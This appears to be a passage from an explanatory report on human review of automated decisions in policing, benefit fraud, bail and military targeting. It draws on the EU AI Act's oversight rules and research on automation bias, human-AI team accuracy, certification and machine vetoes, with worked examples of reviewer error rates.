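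Most other police uses of face recognition count as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, test accuracy, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although a government can exempt the police if it considers this disproportionate. Police will also need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority to search recorded images for a particular suspect. They will not need it for the first search to identify him from facts directly linked to the crime, which is the kind of search that led to Robert Williams's arrest.

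These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The Act also treats systems that decide on public benefits as high-risk, but it doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people. It might therefore not cover a system like MiDAS, although simple rules caused much of the harm in Michigan.

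### Conditions for approval

Because the law sets so few conditions, an approver has to write the missing ones into the permission. For face searches after a serious crime, the most important condition is that police find evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's appearance, such as phone records, before they arrest anyone or hold a line-up. The force should also keep the full list of candidates from each search and give it to the defence. Robert Williams's lawyers could use his ninth place on the list to challenge the match, and other defendants need the same chance.

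Benefit fraud software can reasonably choose which claims an investigator reads first. It shouldn't record fraud or collect money until an investigator has established intent and the claimant has had a real opportunity to reply. Investigators should also check a random sample of claims that the software did not flag.

A police force can test its whole process before using it on live cases. It could take 300 old cases in which DNA has established the culprit, remove each culprit's photograph from the database, and give the crime-scene pictures to detectives who don't know who did it. Every candidate the software returned would then be innocent of the crime. If the detectives never asked to arrest one of them, the force could be 95 percent confident that they would ask to arrest an innocent person in fewer than 1 percent of similar searches.

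## Check whether human approval makes the choice safer

Many rules require a person to approve a machine's choice because people doubt the machine. Police departments instruct detectives to treat a face match as a lead, and Pentagon officials say that a human takes part in every critical decision. Such a rule makes the choice safer only if the person notices and stops wrong proposals. An approver can measure how often that happens.

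### What a reviewer needs

The campaigners who first called for "meaningful human control" of weapons wanted at least three things for each attack: adequate information, a positive action by a person, and someone who answers for the result (Smith, 2016, *Controlling Humans and Machines*). A positive action means that a person orders the attack rather than merely failing to stop it.

To catch a machine's mistakes, a reviewer needs information that the machine didn't supply. An officer who checks a drone's target using the same blurred image that caused the drone's error will often make the same mistake. The reviewer also needs enough skill to recognise a wrong proposal and real authority to refuse it.

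Above all, the reviewer needs time. An eight-hour shift without breaks has 480 minutes, which leaves 4.8 minutes each for 100 proposals or 28.8 seconds each for 1,000. Suppose one proposal in ten is wrong, and a proper check takes 10 minutes and catches 80 percent of the wrong ones. A reviewer who receives 1,000 proposals can then check 48 properly in a shift. If he approves the rest unchecked, he stops about 4 of the 100 wrong ones. Checking all 1,000 properly in one shift would take 21 reviewers. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, though Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

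Reviewers also reject some proposals that are right. Let e be the share of proposals that are wrong, c the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer stops, and r the share of right proposals that he rejects. Review reduces the total number of mistakes only if

e × c > (1 − e) × r

Suppose a reviewer stops half of the wrong proposals and rejects 5 percent of the right ones. If 100 proposals in 1,000 are wrong, he stops 50 of them and rejects 45 right ones, which is a small gain. If the machine improves until only 10 in 1,000 are wrong, he stops 5 and rejects about 50 right ones, so he adds about ten times as many mistakes as he removes.

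That may still be worthwhile, because wrongly refusing an attack and letting a fighter escape may do less harm than wrongly approving one and killing a family. But the prospect of review can make developers less careful. If they let the machine propose more doubtful targets because somebody will check them, and wrong proposals double from 100 to 200, a reviewer who stops half of them still lets through 100 wrongful attacks, as many as there would have been without review.

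### How people and machines perform together

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the machine performed alone and together. In more than 95 percent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, much as a reviewer does.

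On average, people with a machine's help did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 74 percent of unassisted people. But people and machines together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the machine was better. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Adding a person to a better machine made the results worse than the machine's alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. One research team found both patterns with the same experimental design.

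| Task | People alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people know when to overrule the machine if they are good at the task themselves, and otherwise overrule it in the wrong cases. A human reviewer is therefore most likely to lower the machine's accuracy where it outperforms people, which is also where the case for delegating is strongest.

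A follow-up by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI. It pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. More capable technology has therefore not closed the gap, although many of these experiments probably used models that developers have since replaced, because peer review takes time.

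The newer figures are also less certain than their number suggests, because AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. The two analyses differ on whether explanations help. In the earlier one, showing people the machine's reasons or its level of confidence made no significant difference. In the newer one, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but not by enough to show that people and AI together outperformed the better of the two working alone.

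Giving people and machines separate parts of the task looks more promising. In the 2026 analysis, this division was associated with better results on both comparisons, but the experiments that used it may also have differed in other ways. Police could divide the work by having software search for similar faces while a detective, who does not see its scores, establishes where each candidate was at the time of the crime.

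### Automation bias among civilians and cadets

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for it in a military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

1. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times.
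2. They then saw ten more aircraft with some features hidden, and had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each.
3. In most cases, they received advice after answering. It came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and chance determined whether it was right.
4. They could then keep their answer or change it.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 19 percent among people least familiar with AI, 29 percent among those with some familiarity, and 22 percent among the most familiar. A little exposure to AI may therefore make people more willing to follow it. But these figures only measure how often people changed their answers, which is sensible when the original answer was wrong and the advice was good.

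Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared their results with those of 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed wrong advice from the AI 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still being tested, whereas the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

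Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish that. The cadets already knew more about AI, and they took the test three years after the civilians. The "AI" was also only a line of text on a screen. An officer who has used a real system for months and seen it succeed hundreds of times may trust it more. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The cadets' 8.3 percent is therefore a poor guide to how a tired officer would perform with a machine that is nearly always right.

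People can also trust a machine too little. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Vincennes's combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected that identification and shot the plane down. They also report that both groups in the cadet experiment rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates the problem. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the number of all easier trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), so it seems to include trials in which the advice only confirmed the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right and kept his answer would count as rejecting good advice.

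### A judge who often refused the advice

The Wisconsin bail trial tested a risk score with a judge who had independent information and full legal authority over the decision. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that court staff gave the judge the score only if the case number was even. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record.

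The judge used that freedom to refuse the score's recommendation of cash bail in 162 of the 335 cases where the judge had seen it, or 48 percent, according to figures in Ben-Michael and colleagues. The judge released 705 defendants on a signature in each group, so the score didn't make the decisions harsher overall. Preliminary results suggested that it might have made them more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky. An approver who looked only at the total would miss this difference.

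This judge clearly didn't just follow the advice, but the advice still didn't reduce mistakes, probably because the score alone was less accurate than the judge. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, Dyevre (2026) concludes that such tools have so far had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing decisions. An independent reviewer can protect people from a machine that gives poor advice, but the approver then has to ask why the court needs the machine.

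### Options the reviewer never sees

If a machine compares 1,000 options and shows a reviewer only the top-ranked one, the reviewer can't examine the 999 it rejected. Suppose a targeting program proposes bombing a command post at noon and forecasts three civilian deaths. The reviewer confirms that the post is a military objective, judges three deaths acceptable and approves the strike. He doesn't know that the program also evaluated a midnight strike, forecast no civilian deaths, and ranked it lower because its designers had set it to penalize delay heavily.

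When several military objectives offer a similar advantage, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to choose the one where they expect an attack to endanger civilians least. A reviewer who sees only one target can't check whether the choice follows this rule. The machine's estimate for that target also tends to be too favorable, because the machine picked the option with the best estimate (the optimizer's curse), and the reviewer has no other estimates to compare it with.

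Showing a few alternatives helps with this. They should differ in kind, because the second-best of 1,000 bombing plans may be the best one carried out two minutes later. A useful screen might show the best plan that uses a smaller weapon, the best plan that waits, and the option of not attacking, with the expected deaths for each. In a face search, it would show the whole list of candidates and how close their scores are. But reviewing four options in 28.8 seconds leaves only 7.2 seconds for each, so the approver also has to reduce the number of proposals.

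Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. An analyst might classify a vehicle as military or civilian and only then learn what the software decided. This prevents the software from influencing the first answer, and the record shows how often the analyst and the software were each right when they disagreed. Everyone in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment answered first, so the experiment doesn't show how much this helps, but participants still followed some bad advice. Answering first also takes longer, and is impossible when the task is to pick one person out of millions. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs against automation bias make people examine the output critically and verify it independently.

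The most direct way to measure a reviewer's vigilance is to insert errors that the supervisor knows about. Airports do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. Suppose a supervisor slips 10 false proposals into each of six shifts, and the reviewer stops 45 of the 60, or 75 percent. His true rate is probably between 63 and 84 percent. If the approver had assumed 95 percent, the test has shown that this was wrong before anyone was hurt.

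The inserted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes. Supervisors can insert only the kinds of error they already know about. They should also include correct proposals, to measure how often reviewers wrongly refuse them. For a weapon, engineers have to guarantee that a false target can never lead to a real launch, even if the reviewer approves it. Running the test on a training system that looks the same is safer, provided the reviewers can't tell which system they are using.

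### Approving each choice

The best argument for requiring a person to approve every attack is that it limits the damage a fault can do. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, distinguishes three arrangements. In semi-autonomous operation, the machine stops and waits for approval. In supervised operation, it continues unless a person intervenes. In fully autonomous operation, nobody can intervene in time.

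Suppose a battery with 16 missiles starts mistaking airliners for bombers and launches one missile every 4 seconds. If an operator supervises it and takes 20 seconds to understand the problem and stop it, the battery launches about five missiles. If nobody is supervising, it can launch all 16. If it has to wait for approval, it launches only those the operator wrongly approves. Once he recognises the fault, he can refuse every later proposal and warn other units that use the same software. Approval therefore helps protect against correlated failure, which testing may not reveal.

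Human approval doesn't prevent an error when the reviewer makes the same mistake as the machine. The Patriot crew did this when they fired on the Tornado, as did a remote agent who misread a school bus's signals for a Waymo car. Approval also requires a communication link, which an enemy can jam, and enough time to use it. If either is missing, the weapon must hold fire or act alone, so an approver should ask which it will do.

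### Certifying the machine beforehand

Cummings argues that approval during combat is far from meaningful control, because people are under time pressure and stress and have too much information. Her *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) describes how American fighter pilots mistook two of their own army's helicopters for Iraqi ones over northern Iraq in 1994 and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. People were in control throughout, and one investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

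She would replace it with "meaningful human certification", which has two layers. A senior decision-maker first certifies that a target is lawful and states the conditions under which forces may attack it. Testers separately certify that the weapon can find that target, respond to changes and follow the rules of engagement better than a person could in similar circumstances. She proposes this here for offensive autonomous weapons in general, and her later work applies it to weapons that move too fast to supervise.

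A Tomahawk cruise missile already meets her standard when the target is a building whose position is known, because it compares the ground below with stored maps and doesn't rely on machine learning. A weapon that uses learned computer vision to look for moving targets doesn't meet it. She admits that nobody has worked out how to certify such systems, for weapons or for cars. She also wants to end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents, which would give them a stronger reason to test.

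Certification gives experts months instead of seconds to work, but it can't respond to later changes, such as a school opening in a target building. It also can't correct a bad decision in the other layer. In 1999 an American aircraft accurately bombed the coordinates it had been given, but planners with faulty maps had supplied the wrong ones. The bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. Cummings replies that in such cases it is at least clear who was responsible.

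Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would also move people away from controlling individual actions. They start from mission command, in which an officer tells subordinates what to achieve, sets limits and the acceptable risk, and lets them decide how to do it. They think controlling every action would amount to micromanaging machines. They also note that the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

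Mission command relies on subordinates who understand an order's purpose well enough to depart from the plan when it no longer makes sense. An officer can trust a lieutenant to do this after years of shared training. To trust a machine, the officer would need test results showing that it recognises when to stop, so mission command of machines still depends on certification.

### Letting the machine only refuse

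Smith considers the reverse arrangement, in which only a person can decide to use force, but the machine can prevent it. For example, a weapon might be programmed not to fire at a hospital's coordinates.

If the machine can only block attacks that soldiers order, its mistakes can't start one. Suppose soldiers order 1,000 attacks, of which 20 are wrongful, and the machine blocks 60 percent of the wrongful ones and 3 percent of the rest. It prevents 12 wrongful attacks and blocks about 29 lawful ones. The machine doesn't have to be better than soldiers at identifying targets, as long as it catches some mistakes they miss.

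One of the 29 blocked attacks might be a soldier's only defence against someone about to kill him. Designers could add an override for self-defence and record every use, but a soldier who can always override the machine no longer has to obey it. Early in the Cold War, the US Air Force generally opposed a similar limit, technical locks on nuclear weapons, because the locks might make the weapons harder to use in a war. Drivers also accept few such limits. Most cars, for example, will start for someone who is drunk.

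Soldiers may also shoot more readily if they expect the machine to stop their mistakes. In the example, they order 20 wrongful attacks and 8 get through. If they became careless and ordered 50, 20 would get through, as many as without the machine.

Smith also objects that a veto can turn into target selection. A pilot might release a weapon over a valley full of vehicles and rely on it to spare everything except tanks. The weapon would then be choosing what to destroy, even though engineers could call this a human attack with a machine veto. One way to tell a veto from target selection is to ask whether the attack would still be lawful if the veto failed. It might be lawful if an officer has identified one tank and the weapon only checks for civilians nearby. But if he has released the weapon over a valley that also contains buses, the attack would be unlawful without the veto, and the approver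 should test the system as an autonomous weapon.

A veto has fewer drawbacks in police work, where a refusal usually causes only delay. Software could block a request for an arrest warrant until a detective has entered evidence other than the suspect's appearance. The software couldn't assess the quality of that evidence, but it would have stopped some detectives from treating a match as enough for an arrest.

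### What Article 14 requires

From December 2027, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will govern human oversight of high-risk systems. The Act excludes systems that are only for military use, so this covers face searches and benefit decisions but not weapons. In proportion to the risk, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
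- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These articles cover most of what a reviewer needs, but neither sets a minimum time for each decision or a maximum number of cases per shift. It is also easier to make reviewers aware of automation bias than to help them resist it. A police force could give every analyst an hour's course on it and then send each of them 1,000 matches a day.

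Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a face match separately. This rule covers every high-risk system that identifies people remotely from physical features, and both checkers must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The possible exemption extends to border and asylum authorities as well as the police. Under the Act's introductory notes, one of the two checkers can be the person operating the system, and an automatic record of both checks may be enough.

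How much a second checker helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20 percent of lookalikes. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4 percent. But if 15 in every 100 lookalikes resemble the culprit closely enough to fool anyone, both will confirm at least 15 percent. Requiring both to confirm a match also means losing more correct matches. If each checker independently rejects 10 percent of those, the pair will lose 19 percent. A force can make shared mistakes less likely by hiding the first checker's answer from the second, and by asking the second to check something other than the face, such as the suspect's height or where he was that day.
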